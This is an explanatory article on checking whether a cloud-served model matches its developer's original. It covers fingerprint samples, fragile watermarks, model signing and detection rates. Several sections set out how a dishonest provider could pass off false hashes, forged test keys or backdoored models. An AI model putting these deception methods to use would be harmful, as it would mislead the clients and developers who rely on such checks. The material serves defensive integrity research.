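# Private and Public Verification of Deployed Model Integrity, and How Counterfeit Verification Keys Fool Clients

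## Who can check a deployed model, and with what

Model integrity verification checks that a machine-learning model running on someone else's computers is still the model its developer released. It is needed because one company often trains a model, a cloud service such as Amazon SageMaker runs it, and paying customers send it inputs and receive outputs through an API. Nobody outside the cloud service can see which model produced a given output. If the service swaps in a cheaper model, or an intruder plants a hidden fault, most answers may stay the same.

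Researchers have built checks for the integrity of deployed models since about 2018, first for image classifiers and more recently for language models. They classify these checks by who can run them. Only the developer can perform private verification, while any customer can perform public verification. The distinction matters because the party under suspicion often runs the model and so handles every query a checker sends.

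### From upload to answer

The developer trains the model and keeps the original copy. The provider runs the model on its machines and answers queries. The client pays for those queries and holds no copy. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) proposes checks that any client can run. It adds a fourth party, the model agent, a broker who sells access to a model someone else built. The agent is responsible to its customers for what the provider serves, but it can't inspect the model any more than they can.

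Someone with white-box access to a model can read its parameters, the numbers learned during training, while someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. The developer has white-box access to the original model but only black-box access to the copy that the provider serves. The provider has white-box access to both, since it received the original and controls whatever replaced it. Some black-box APIs return a probability for every possible answer, while others return only the top one, which leaves a checker with much less to compare.

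*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) lists the points along this route where a model can be compromised. Suppose a developer has trained a face-recognition model to control entry to a building. During the upload, an attacker can exploit a weakness in the cloud's network protocols to change the file. Later, an attacker can use a hole in the storage system to replace the file with a compromised version. When the model goes live, the provider has full read and write access to it, and the developer can't see what happens at any of these stages.

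Some changes to a deployed model are malicious, and others are meant to save money. A backdoor (some papers say "trojan") makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a trigger. He and colleagues describe an altered model that recognises people correctly unless they wear a particular pair of glasses, in which case it identifies them all as the same man. An attacker can also fine-tune a model, or train it further, on malicious examples so that it misreads stop signs but still does well on every other sign. A provider may compress the model to save money. He and colleagues cite a result in which compression cut the storage for VGG-16, an image classifier, by a factor of 49 and reduced accuracy by 0.33%, a drop that a client measuring accuracy would hardly notice. The provider can also replace the original with a smaller model and serve it under the original's name.

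Differences in today's hosted language models need not involve cheating. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a public model name refers to a configuration of parameters, hidden instructions, safety filters and serving software. Companies update these on their own schedules, often without changing the name. A third-party host may also serve a quantized version (one with less precise numbers) or a distilled one (a smaller model trained to imitate the original). Integrity in the strict sense covers only the model, and it fails if the served model differs from the released one for any reason. Checking only the answers doesn't always reveal whether the model or a filter in front of it has changed.

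### What a checker compares against

Every check needs a reference, usually called a verification key. The simplest is a hash code. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. Comparing the served file's code with the original's would show the developer whether the model had been altered, but only the provider can read the served file. The checker therefore has to accept whatever code the provider reports, and a dishonest provider can report a false one. He et al. rejected hashes for this reason.

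The other keys consist of inputs paired with the original model's answers. Wang and colleagues write such a key as pairs $(s_i, r_i)$ with $r_i = f(s_i)$, where $f$ is the original model. The checker sends each $s_i$ to the served model $f'$ and concludes that someone has altered the model if any $f'(s_i)$ differs from $r_i$.

A developer can get these inputs in two ways. To make watermark samples, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a chosen input, for instance a fixed wrong label for any picture that carries a certain pattern. This takes extra training and can reduce the model's accuracy. Fingerprint samples don't require changing the model. The developer searches for inputs whose answers from the original model are easily changed, typically inputs close to a decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. A small change to the parameters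 shifts the boundary, so inputs that were just on one side of it end up on the other.

Language models need a looser comparison because the same prompt can produce different answers. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the key is a set of answer frequencies. The verifier first collects many answers to each of a set of prompts from a deployment it trusts, then collects answers to some of the same prompts from the service under test. It measures the average distance between the two sets of frequencies and accepts the service's claim if the distance is below a threshold. The threshold introduces a source of error that exact label matching avoids, because honest services fail if it is too low and altered models pass if it is too high.

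The word "watermark" causes some confusion here because its older use has nearly the opposite aim. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) traces model watermarks back to 2017, when researchers wanted to prove who owned a stolen model. An ownership watermark has to survive compression and fine-tuning, because a thief will do both, while an integrity watermark should break under the same changes. Finding an ownership watermark intact in a served model is therefore almost no evidence of integrity, since it was designed to survive the alterations the checker is looking for. The survey uses "fragile watermark" for both trained-in samples and fingerprint samples. It also describes a "semi-fragile" design that tolerates pruning, the removal of unimportant connections, and breaks only under attacks such as backdoors. Whether a developer would want that depends on the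 contract, since a client who pays for the full model is short-changed by a pruned one, even if it is safe.

### Who can run the check, and whether the key is secret

Private verification is a check that only the developer, or someone who holds the developer's secret, can do, while public verification is one that any client can do without taking the provider's word.

A check is private when one party holds the key. Wang and colleagues also describe private methods as assuming an honest provider, which seems too strong. They classify the method of He and colleagues as private, but its threat model includes a dishonest provider, and the developer generates the key locally from the original model before uploading anything. A private check requires trust in the provider only if the provider issues the key or handles it in transit.

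The two words also blur who can run a check with whether the key has to stay secret, and all four combinations exist.

| | Provider must not learn the key beforehand | Provider may know the key |
|---|---|---|
| Only a party with special access can check | Fingerprint samples that the developer keeps to itself (He and colleagues) | A published hash of the original, which only someone who can read the served file can compare |
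| Any client can check | Samples that a trusted server hands out for one use each (Wang and colleagues) | Storage and computation proofs with a public key |

The bottom right corner is the most comfortable position, and it comes from cryptography. A customer who leaves a large file with a server may later want to check, without downloading the file, that the server still has it. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) had the owner compute a tag for each block of the file and store the tags with the file. The checker names some random blocks, and the server has to combine those blocks and their tags into a short proof. One variant lets anyone issue the challenge. Their later journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, compares the advantages of this variant to those of public-key over symmetric-key cryptography.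 A correction to the 2007 paper concerned only this public feature and restored it by limiting the size of the blocks.

*Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, published by Shacham and Waters in 2008, presents both a private and a public scheme. In the private scheme, the tag for block $m_i$ is $\sigma_i = f_k(i) + \alpha m_i$, where $f$ is a function that gives random-looking values under a key, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are the owner's secrets. The checker needs both secrets to test the server's reply, but the owner can never publish them, because a server that had them could compute a matching tag for any data. In the public scheme, the owner makes each tag as a digital signature with a private key $x$ and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the tags. The server can read the public key too, but it needs $x$ to make a new tag. For a long time, an owner had to choose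 between the two kinds of check. Hanser and Slamanig remarked that no efficient scheme offered both at once.

Test inputs for a model work like the private scheme, because anyone who holds the inputs and their answers can use them either to check the service or to return the right answers while running something else. Wang and colleagues want every client to be able to check, so they limit this risk by making each key disposable. A client gets fresh samples from an independent server and uses them once, within a limited time. The samples must still be kept secret, but only for a short time, and the independent server is responsible for guarding them.

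*How to Delegate and Verify in Public* (Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan, 2012) extended public verification from stored files to computation, which is what a served model performs. In the paper's example, a doctor at a clinic chooses a computationally demanding data analysis and completes a demanding set-up once. Lab assistants can then send patients' data to the cloud, and each patient can use a verification key to confirm that the cloud returned the correct result. The cloud cannot cheat even if it knows the verification key. The encryption methods available at the time limited the scheme to fairly simple logical formulas, far simpler than a neural network. Everyone in the clinic also has to trust the doctor, who did the set-up. Similarly, a client who checks a model with the developer's key can confirm that the served model matches the developer's original, but has to trust the developer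 about what that original was.

### How many queries a check takes

For checks that use test inputs, the basic sum is short. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, define an input's sensitivity as the probability that its label changes when someone alters the model in one of a specified set of ways. Call the average of this over the test inputs the flip rate, $p$. If the checker sends $n$ independent inputs, the chance that none of them gives a changed answer is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one mismatch is

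$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Hoque and colleagues measured flip rates on nine combinations of image classifier and dataset, with 30 altered models for each. The alterations ran from backdoors and fine-tuning to quantization and pruning. Fingerprint samples made by the PublicCheck method flipped 29.35% of the time, samples made by the method of He and colleagues 12.99%, and ordinary images 7.095%. With those rates rounded, the formula gives:

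| Flip rate $p$ | Chance of a mismatch, $n=5$ | Chance of a mismatch, $n=10$ | Inputs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 83% | 97% | 13 |
| 0.13 | 50% | 75% | 34 |
| 0.07 | 30% | 52% | 64 |

Well-chosen inputs reduce the number of queries needed, but ordinary inputs also work if the checker can send a few dozen. The same formula explains why spot checks on stored files take little work. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that if a server has corrupted 1% of a file's blocks, checking 460 random blocks exposes the corruption with more than 99% probability, whether the file has ten thousand blocks or a million.

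These detection rates are lower than those in the original papers. Wang and colleagues reported 100% detection with five queries, and He and colleagues reported above 99% with fewer than ten. With a single sample at the default setting, Wang and colleagues detected an altered model about 59% of the time, twice the rate that Hoque and colleagues found. The later study tested a wider mix of alterations, which probably explains part of the difference. A checker who doesn't know how the provider may have altered the model should plan with the lower rate.

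The formula also assumes that samples detect alterations independently. At the coarsest setting that Wang and colleagues tried, one sample caught 30.3% of alterations. From that rate, the formula predicts 76% for four samples and 84% for five, close to the measured rates of about 80% and 84%. At the default setting, two samples caught 95%, more than the predicted 83%, perhaps because each new sample tested a different stretch of the decision boundary.

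An average flip rate can also overstate how many altered models a test will catch. If half of all altered models flip 60% of the test inputs and the other half flip none, the average is still 0.3, but five inputs catch just under half of the altered models instead of 83%. Adding more inputs will not catch the models that flip none. A backdoor that barely changes the decision boundary away from its trigger would be close to this case.

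A cautious checker may also want more than one mismatch before accusing anyone. Hoque and colleagues estimate that seeing ten mismatches with 95% probability takes 221 queries for ordinary images. All of these calculations hold only if the provider runs the test inputs through the same model as everything else. If the provider can recognise them and answer from a saved copy of the original, $p$ drops towards zero and a larger $n$ helps very little.

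## How a provider passes off false hashes and forged samples

Ten well-chosen test inputs can expose an altered model only if the answers recorded with them in the verification key came from the original model. A client has no copy of the original, so it can't tell from the key alone which model produced the answers. A dishonest provider can therefore supply a counterfeit key that the altered model is certain to pass, either by making its own key or by changing the developer's before the client gets it.

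In their threat model, Wang and colleagues briefly note that a dishonest provider may publish a false hash code, forge the keys or tamper with the results of the check. Their experiments deal with recognising or passing genuine samples, which takes a provider much more skill than faking the key.

### False hashes

Suppose a developer uploads a model file whose hash is $h$, and the provider replaces it with an altered file whose hash is $h'$. The provider can then publish $h'$ as the model's official hash, so anyone who compares the served file with that reference will find a match. Even an auditor who hashes the served file inside the data centre would find a match if the reference came from the provider.

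Alternatively, the provider can keep reporting $h$ while serving the altered file. This also fools the developer, who knows $h$ but can't read the served file. Asking for the file doesn't help, because the provider can return the original while answering clients with an altered model, as He et al. point out.

A developer might try to prevent this with a random challenge. For each check, the developer picks a new random number $c$ and asks for $H(c \,\|\, F)$, the hash of that number followed by the whole file $F$. The provider can't compute this value in advance, so it needs the file to respond. But if it has kept a copy of the original, it can hash that copy and return the right value while still answering every client with the altered model, because computing the hash doesn't involve the model that produces the answers.

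The storage proofs of Ateniese and colleagues, and of Shacham and Waters, have the same limit when applied to a served model. They show that the server still has the file, which is what a backup customer wants to know. But a model API client is paying for answers, and the proofs don't show that the stored model produced them.

A random challenge forces the provider to keep the original model, which removes the motive of saving storage. The compressed VGG-16 needs only a 49th of the original's storage, but a provider that has to keep both versions uses about 102% of the original space. A provider that swapped in a simpler model to save computing time still saves it, because an unused file on a disk takes no computing time. An attacker who planted a backdoor wasn't trying to save storage, so having to keep the original doesn't remove their motive.

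A hash can also change when the model's behavior doesn't, which gives a dishonest provider an excuse for publishing a new one. Gao and colleagues note that editing a comment in a model's files is enough to change the hash. Converting the model to another file format also changes it. The client therefore can't tell from a new hash whether the provider had a good reason to publish it.

Gao and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Guan and colleagues that hides a model's hash among the parameters that affect accuracy least. Recovering the hash requires reading the parameters, which a client with only API access can't do. If the client asks the provider to recover it, the provider can run the procedure on the stored original instead of the deployed model.

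### Forged samples

Forging a set of test samples is even easier. The provider runs some inputs through the altered model $f'$ and issues the pairs $(s_i, f'(s_i))$ as the key. When the client sends $s_i$ to the service, the same model gives the same answer. The client is comparing the altered model with itself, not with the original as it believes. This works with any inputs, however much the provider has changed the model.

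A client might ask the developer to check such a key, and the developer would find that some of the answers are wrong for the original model. A more careful provider could avoid this by keeping only inputs on which the original and altered models agree. If the altered model answers 30% of inputs differently, collecting ten that pass takes about 14 tries. Every answer in the key then matches the original's, so the developer would find no mistakes, but the key leaves out the inputs that would have revealed the change. Checking the answers is therefore not enough, and someone independent of the provider also has to choose the inputs.

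The provider can also train its own watermark into the altered model. Gao and colleagues describe methods intended for developers, but a provider could apply them to the altered model instead of the original. In one, Zhu and colleagues train a model in two stages so that chosen test samples end up near its decision boundary. In another, Lao and colleagues fine-tune the boundary so that different models carry different signatures.

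This takes more work than copying down answers, but the key looks more convincing because an answer that no ordinary model would give looks like a mark left by the developer. The key would also detect real changes, so the provider could alter a few parameters in front of a sceptical client and show that the check fails. The demonstration would be genuine, but it would show only that the key detects changes to the model it was made from, which the provider had already altered.

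### Checks that the provider runs

The provider can also skip the key, run the check itself and tell the client that the model is intact without giving any evidence. Wang and colleagues object to providers validating themselves because a provider can profit from being dishonest.

Model hubs, the websites where developers publish model files for download, offer a similar service. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, explains that a hub can check a model's files at upload and display a "verified" badge. Users who trust the hub can rely on the badge, and others can download the files and run the check themselves. An API client can't download the files, so it has to trust the provider.

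Still, a check run by an honest provider can catch an outside attacker who has replaced a file in storage. He et al. worry that even an honest provider may not check often, and that the developer may find out about the damage too late.

### Ten forged pairs and ten genuine pairs

Suppose a provider serves an altered image classifier, and each genuine fingerprint sample has a 30% chance of revealing the change, about the rate Hoque and colleagues measured for PublicCheck samples. A client who checks ten genuine samples detects the change with probability $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$.

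If the client instead uses ten pairs that the provider copied from the altered model, each is certain to match. The chance of a mismatch is $1 - 1^{10} = 0$, and even ten thousand pairs would leave it at zero. An honest provider's key would also produce ten matches, so the client can't tell from the result whether the provider is cheating.

Mixed keys fall in between, because only the genuine pairs can reveal anything:

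| Source of the ten pairs | Genuine pairs | Chance of at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| All from the developer | 10 | 97% |
| Half from the developer, half from the provider | 5 | 83% |
| Three from the developer, seven from the provider | 3 | 66% |
| All from the provider | 0 | 0% |

Three pairs that come directly from the developer are therefore worth more than any number from the provider.

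A provider that intercepts the developer's key on its way to the client can run the key's ten inputs through the altered model and replace only the answers that differ from the model's. On average, it would replace three and leave the rest as the developer wrote them.

### Who is fooled

Wang and colleagues don't make clear who is fooled by a counterfeit key. They write that in private verification only developers can use the service to check the model, then add that "they can be fooled by the counterfeit verification keys" from the provider. Grammatically, "they" refers to the developers. But in the paper's abstract, the model's users have to trust the provider because they can't run a private check. The threat model also describes forging keys to convince "the user".

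The argument is much stronger for clients than for developers. A developer who makes the key from a local copy of the model, as He and colleagues propose, never receives one from the provider, so the provider has no chance to forge it. The developer still has to worry about a different attack, in which the provider recognises the test queries.

This protection depends on where the local copy came from. Cloud companies also rent out machines for training, and a developer who trains a model there has to download the result from the provider. If the provider altered the model before the download, every key made from that copy would match the altered service. The same could happen to a developer who deleted the original and later downloaded it again from the provider. He et al. leave training out of their threat model because a developer can train locally or download a model from a verified public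 collection.

Clients are in a worse position than the developer because they have to get the key from someone else, and the provider could have made or changed it before it reaches them. A model agent, the broker between developer and client, may be no better off. If an agent makes a key by querying the provider's API and recording the answers, it unknowingly forges the key for the provider. Wang and colleagues' independent server avoids this by making the samples from the original model, which the developer sends to it. A client who gets its key this way is as safe from forgery as the developer, as long as the server is honest.

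### What a developer's signature adds

The obvious fix is for the developer to sign the verification key. The provider can still pass the key on, but if the provider changes it, anyone with the developer's public key can detect that the signature is no longer valid.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing standard for signing all the files that make up a model, such as its parameters, its settings and the tokenizer that splits text into units the model can process. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

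Developers can sign with a key they manage themselves, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, which issues short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that the certificates are short-lived because attackers who steal a long-lived key can use it to sign malicious files.

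CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA says the signatures let users confirm where a model came from. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Version 1.1 of the signing software came out around October 2025, and Maruseac said in July 2026 that version 1.2 would follow soon. He also said the standard still needed wider adoption in model hubs and software that loads and runs models.

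Signing stops the provider from passing off $h'$ as the official hash, since the developer never signed it. It also stops the provider from editing test samples, if the developer signs those. However, the client has to get the developer's public key, or at least the developer's identity, from somewhere other than the provider. The OMS format accepts self-signed certificates. A provider that supplies both the signature and the developer's supposed public key can sign anything.

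A familiar name doesn't prove that a model is genuine either. Maruseac says that several accounts on the Hugging Face hub offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a model with the right name can still be malicious.

The provider can also use a genuine signature for the wrong model. Suppose a developer sells a large model and a small one and signs a key for each. The provider could serve the small model under the large one's name and give clients the small model's key. The signature would be valid and every answer would match. To prevent this, the developer must include the model's name and version in what it signs, and the client must check them.

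Leaving out a signed statement can also mislead a client. In version 2, OpenSSF plans to gather all the signed statements about a model into one file. One of these might say that the model is a quantized version of another. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. The signatures on the remaining statements would still be valid, so a client might not learn that the model was quantized.

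### Which model answers

An API client can't confirm from a valid signature alone that the provider is running the signed model. CoSAI's procedure for checking a signed model is to validate the signature on the manifest, then recompute the hashes of the files on disk and compare them with the manifest. The client can validate the signature if the provider or developer gives it the manifest, but it can't recompute the hashes because it can't read the provider's disk.

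According to CoSAI, a valid signature shows that nobody tampered with the files between the developer signing them and the consumer checking them. CoSAI recommends checking immediately before loading the model into memory. But the "consumer" is whoever loads the files, which for a hosted model is the provider. The signature therefore protects the provider from a tampered download, but it doesn't stop a dishonest provider from verifying the original files and then loading a different model.

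Maruseac hopes that widely used model-running software such as PyTorch will eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification. This would help people who run models on their own machines, but a dishonest provider could remove the check from its copy of PyTorch. Maruseac and colleagues write that signing gives end users confidence that the models they are running are unmodified, which is reasonable for someone who downloads a model but not for someone who queries one through an API.

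Signed test samples can check more than signed files can, because the client sends them to the running service. The OMS format doesn't support them yet, but CoSAI wants developers to be able to sign statements about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. A developer could sign a list of inputs and answers in the same way. The client would then know the pairs were genuine, and ten of them would have the full 97% chance of exposing the altered model in the example.

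But a signature doesn't keep the list secret, so the developer would still have to privately send each client different pairs, much as Wang and colleagues' independent server does.

Another idea is to sign the model's answers. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a single-author early draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, Sharif (2026) notes that current signatures cover stored model files but not answers. In Sharif's design, the service attaches a signature to every answer, covering the hashes of the client's request, the answer and the model's parameters. The client can then confirm that nobody changed the answer in transit, and can compare the parameter hash with the developer's.

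The provider holds the signing key and its software fills in the parameter hash, so a dishonest provider can put the original model's hash on every answer from the altered model. Sharif names silent substitution of a cheaper model as a threat, but doesn't discuss, in the draft's security section, a provider that signs a false parameter hash with its own key. Signed answers could still help a client in a later dispute. If an employee or a court order revealed the substitution, the client would have a signed false statement for every query it had paid for.

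Tying an answer to the model that produced it requires evidence that the provider can't simply write itself, for example a statement from a processor about which code and data it has loaded. Without that, the available repairs deal with the deceptions as follows:

| Deception | Who can be fooled | Repair | What the repair leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider publishes the altered model's hash as the reference | Anyone who gets the reference from the provider, including an auditor who can read the served file | The developer signs the hash, and the checker gets the developer's public key elsewhere | Whether the provider serves the file with that hash |
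| The provider repeats the original's hash while serving another model | Anyone who can't read the served file, including the developer | Test the running service with genuine samples | Whether the provider recognises the samples or has trained the model to pass them |
| The provider copies test answers from the altered model, or trains its own watermark into it | Clients and agents who get the key through the provider, and developers whose only copy came from the provider | The developer chooses the inputs, records the original's answers and signs the pairs | Whether the samples stay secret until the client uses them |
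| The provider issues a genuine signed key for a different model | Clients who check the signature but not what it covers | The developer signs the model's name and version along with the key | Whether the model that passes the test also answers ordinary queries |
| The provider runs the check and reports "intact" | Clients, and developers who rely on the report | The client or developer sends the test queries itself | Where a client can get a genuine key |

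## The case for tests that only the developer can run

A developer who kept a copy of the model can make its own verification key, so the provider has no chance to forge one. If the developer also keeps the key secret, the provider can't prepare for the inputs it contains.

The answers in the key are hardly secret, because the provider received the original model and can work out the right answer to any input as easily as the developer can. But the provider doesn't know which queries are tests, so if it wants to save money with a cheaper model, it has to run that model on nearly everything, including the tests. The developer therefore has to hide only its choice of inputs, and only until it has used them. It can then discard them and use the original model to make new ones. It should also send the tests from an ordinary client's account, because a provider that recognised the developer's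 account could answer it with the original model.

The developer can also read the original model's parameters, so it can calculate which inputs would reveal a change. The best-known private method, sensitive-sample fingerprinting, depends on this. Zecheng He and colleagues described it in a 2018 preprint and published a later version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019.

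### Finding inputs that reveal small changes

Write the original model as $f(W,x)$, where $x$ is the input and $W$ is the set of parameters the developer wants to protect. Someone then changes those parameters by $\Delta w$. The best test input $v$ is the one for which the outputs of the two models differ most:

$$v = \arg\max_x \left\| f(W+\Delta w, x) - f(W,x) \right\|_2^2.$$

The developer can't solve this directly because it doesn't know $\Delta w$. He and colleagues get round the problem with an approximation. If the change is small, the model's $i$-th output shifts by about

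$$\left(\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right)^{T} \Delta w.$$

The first factor is the gradient, which measures how fast the output moves as each parameter moves. It depends only on the original model and the input, so the developer can compute it before anyone has altered anything. Squaring all the gradients and adding them up gives the input's sensitivity:

$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\|_F^2.$$

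Suppose the last layer of a small network has two neurons and outputs $w_1a_1 + w_2a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how strongly the input activates each neuron. An input with activations of 3 and 0 has a sensitivity of $3^2 + 0^2 = 9$, and raising $w_1$ by 0.1 shifts the output by 0.3. An input with activations of 1 and 0 has a sensitivity of 1, and the same change shifts the output by only 0.1.

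He and colleagues treat the squared shift as proportional to the sensitivity. That is true on average if changes in every direction are equally likely, but it needn't be true of a particular change. In the example, neither input reveals any change to $w_2$. Another reason to keep the test inputs secret is that a provider that knew them could look for alterations that leave all their outputs unchanged. It would have many to choose from, because a network has far more parameters than a developer has test inputs.

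### Making the inputs look ordinary

An input chosen only for its sensitivity might look strange enough for the provider to notice. He et al. therefore add two constraints. Every pixel must have a valid brightness, from 0 to 255, and the finished sample must stay within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a natural image $v_0$.

The search starts from the natural image. At each step, the program makes the small adjustment to the pixels that would raise the sensitivity fastest, then brings any invalid pixel back into range. It stops when the image differs too much from the original or after 1,000 steps. As sensitivity rises, the image looks less like the original, so the developer has to choose between a stronger test and a less conspicuous one.

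The face images that He and colleagues made this way had mild blemishes, and in one dataset they were brighter than the originals. The team also tried adding random noise to images, rotating them and distorting them. All three methods worked better than using untouched photographs but less well than the calculated samples, which also looked more natural.

According to He and colleagues, an attacker could hardly tell a sensitive sample from an ordinary image, but later work gives reason to doubt this. In *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) criticise some earlier methods for producing noise-like images that a provider can easily detect and filter out. Hoque and colleagues have since built detectors that recognise test queries from several methods.

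### Choosing samples that cover the neurons

A single sample can miss a change completely. Many networks use neurons that output exactly zero unless their input is positive. If a sample leaves a neuron at zero, the weights leading out of that neuron are multiplied by zero, so altering them doesn't change the answer. The weight $w_2$ in the small network was multiplied by zero in this way.

The remedy is to choose samples that activate different neurons. He and colleagues generate a pool of 100 sensitive samples and pick the one that activates the most neurons. They then keep adding the sample that activates the most neurons not yet covered, until they have as many samples as they want. This doesn't always find the best possible set, but searching every combination would take too long.

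On a face-recognition network, ten samples chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or about 80%. The network would still pass all ten tests if someone altered only the weights leading out of the other 800.

He et al. also calculated sensitivity only for the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer. The samples can still reveal changes to other layers, since those also affect the answer, but the search doesn't optimize the samples for detecting them. A provider that read the paper could therefore change other layers instead.

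### What the experiments found

He et al. tested the method on four altered models. One was a face recogniser with a backdoor. Two were traffic-sign classifiers that misread stop signs, either as any other sign or as a speed limit of 100 km/h. The fourth was an image classifier compressed by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which reduced its size to a quarter and lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 84.1%. The table gives the share of trials in which the altered model's top label differed from the original's for at least one sample.

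| Alteration | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop sign misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Compression was the hardest to detect, but ten samples detected it 99.96% of the time. The paper's main claim, over 99% detection with fewer than ten queries, is based on these results. The 2019 version claims over 99.95% detection and says that selecting samples cuts the queries needed by up to a thousandfold.

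Ordinary images did much worse, with two of them revealing the first stop-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. Choosing samples to cover different neurons also seems to have helped. One sample detected compression 50.3% of the time, so two would detect it about 75% of the time if they worked independently. The measured rate for two was 84.7%.

The test is stronger when the API returns more information. When the service returned its three most likely labels instead of one, a single sample was enough to detect all four alterations every time. In a separate experiment on a one-layer network, He and colleagues added random noise to 1% of the weights and still detected the change more than 95% of the time.

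These rates are far above the 13% per sample that Hoque and colleagues measured for the same method. They come from He and colleagues, who averaged over 10,000 repeated selections of samples, apparently against one altered model for each attack. The rates therefore show how reliably the samples catch those particular alterations, and a provider may choose others. None of the attacks involved a provider that knew the method and trained its altered model to agree with the original on samples of this kind. Even at 13%, a developer needs only about 34 samples for a 99% chance of detection.

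He and colleagues also claim that the method never raises a false alarm, because an unaltered network always gives the same answer to the same input. This should hold if the provider's software and hardware reproduce the developer's calculations exactly. If they round numbers differently, inputs whose answers change easily are among the first affected, so a careful developer would try its samples beforehand on an unaltered copy running on similar machines.

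The test can't tell a malicious change from a legitimate update, so the developer has to make new samples for each new version it uploads. He and colleagues also assume that the provider executes the model correctly, and leave dishonest execution to other methods, such as secure processors.

### What later methods changed

The 2018 method looks for inputs that shift the output numbers as much as possible. A client or developer who receives only the top label may not see such a shift, since every probability can move without changing which label ranks first. Later researchers therefore looked for inputs close to the decision boundary, where a smaller shift is enough to change the label.

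According to Gao and colleagues, AID, which Aramoon presented in 2021, improves the search for samples that activate neurons and also requires those samples to lie near the boundary. They add that searching through the neurons of a large model can be unacceptably slow.

*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MiSentry, which adds a constraint on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Hoque and colleagues suspect that this constraint makes the samples' outputs less distinctive and so harder for a provider to recognise.

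*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) works with an API that returns only the top label. It spreads its samples more widely over the decision boundary, and Bai and colleagues report that it detects changes better and more efficiently than earlier methods of this type.

### A dishonest provider, but no client

Methods that hide a mark among the parameters assume an honest provider, since only the provider can show the checker the parameters in use. Wang and colleagues describe private verification in general this way, but they are wrong about sensitive samples, which He and colleagues designed with a dishonest provider in mind.

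The 2018 paper describes a method for "customers" to verify a model, by which it means developers who rent space in the cloud. Clients appear only as "end users" who send inputs and receive answers. They never check anything, and He and colleagues don't discuss how a client would learn the result of the developer's check. Private tests protect the developer from a dishonest provider but leave the client to rely on the developer.

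### Why a secret key is hard to share

Research on model ownership had already run into the difficulty with the obvious remedy, which is for the developer to show clients its secret inputs. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) wanted a company to be able to prove that a model somebody else was using was its own. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label, such as "automobile", and trained the model to return those labels. On a ten-class task, a model without this training matched the labels 7% of the time, while the trained model matched all of them and was just as accurate on ordinary images.

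The images and labels, together called the trigger set, are the owner's secret marking key. Adi and colleagues call a set of commitments to them the "verification key". To commit to a secret $x$, the owner combines it with a random string $r$ and publishes $c = \mathrm{Com}(x,r)$. Nobody can work out $x$ from $c$, and the owner can't later claim to have committed to a different secret. To open the commitment, the owner reveals $x$ and $r$ so that anyone can check that they produce $c$.

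The owner has to publish the commitments before any dispute, for instance on a time-stamped public board. Otherwise it could wait to see a rival's model, look for inputs with odd answers and claim to have planted them. When a dispute comes, the checker needs both the commitments and the secret, and does three things:

1. It confirms that the committed labels are wrong. Without this step, anyone could commit to ordinary pictures with correct labels and claim every accurate model.
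2. It confirms that the revealed images and labels match the commitments.
3. It runs the images through the disputed model and accepts the claim if nearly all the committed labels come back.

The check works only once because it reveals the trigger set to the checker. If the set then reaches a thief, the thief can retrain the model to give other answers. Adi and colleagues therefore call their basic scheme privately verifiable and think it suitable for a court, where a judge can be trusted to keep the trigger set secret.

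They suggest two ways to make verification public. The owner could train several trigger sets into the model and reveal a different one each time, but a model can hold only so many before its accuracy suffers. For unlimited checks, the owner could use a zero-knowledge argument, which would convince someone, without revealing anything else, that the model gives the committed labels to the committed images.

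One part of that statement is awkward to prove, since only a person looking at the pictures can tell that their labels are wrong. In Adi and colleagues' solution, the owner commits to more pairs than it needs, then opens about half of them, chosen by a hash of all the commitments. The owner can't steer the choice, because changing any commitment changes the hash. Anyone can look at the opened pairs and see that the labels are wrong. If the owner had included many correctly labelled pictures, some would almost certainly be among the opened pairs. The checker can therefore be confident that at least half of the unopened pairs also have wrong labels, and the zero-knowledge argument covers the unopened pairs.

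This would let the owner prove its claim any number of times, but it wouldn't help an API client. Adi and colleagues outline a procedure in which the owner and the checker both need the model itself to set up the argument, and an API client doesn't have the model. They also left open how to construct an efficient argument.

### Trusted authorities and spare watermarks

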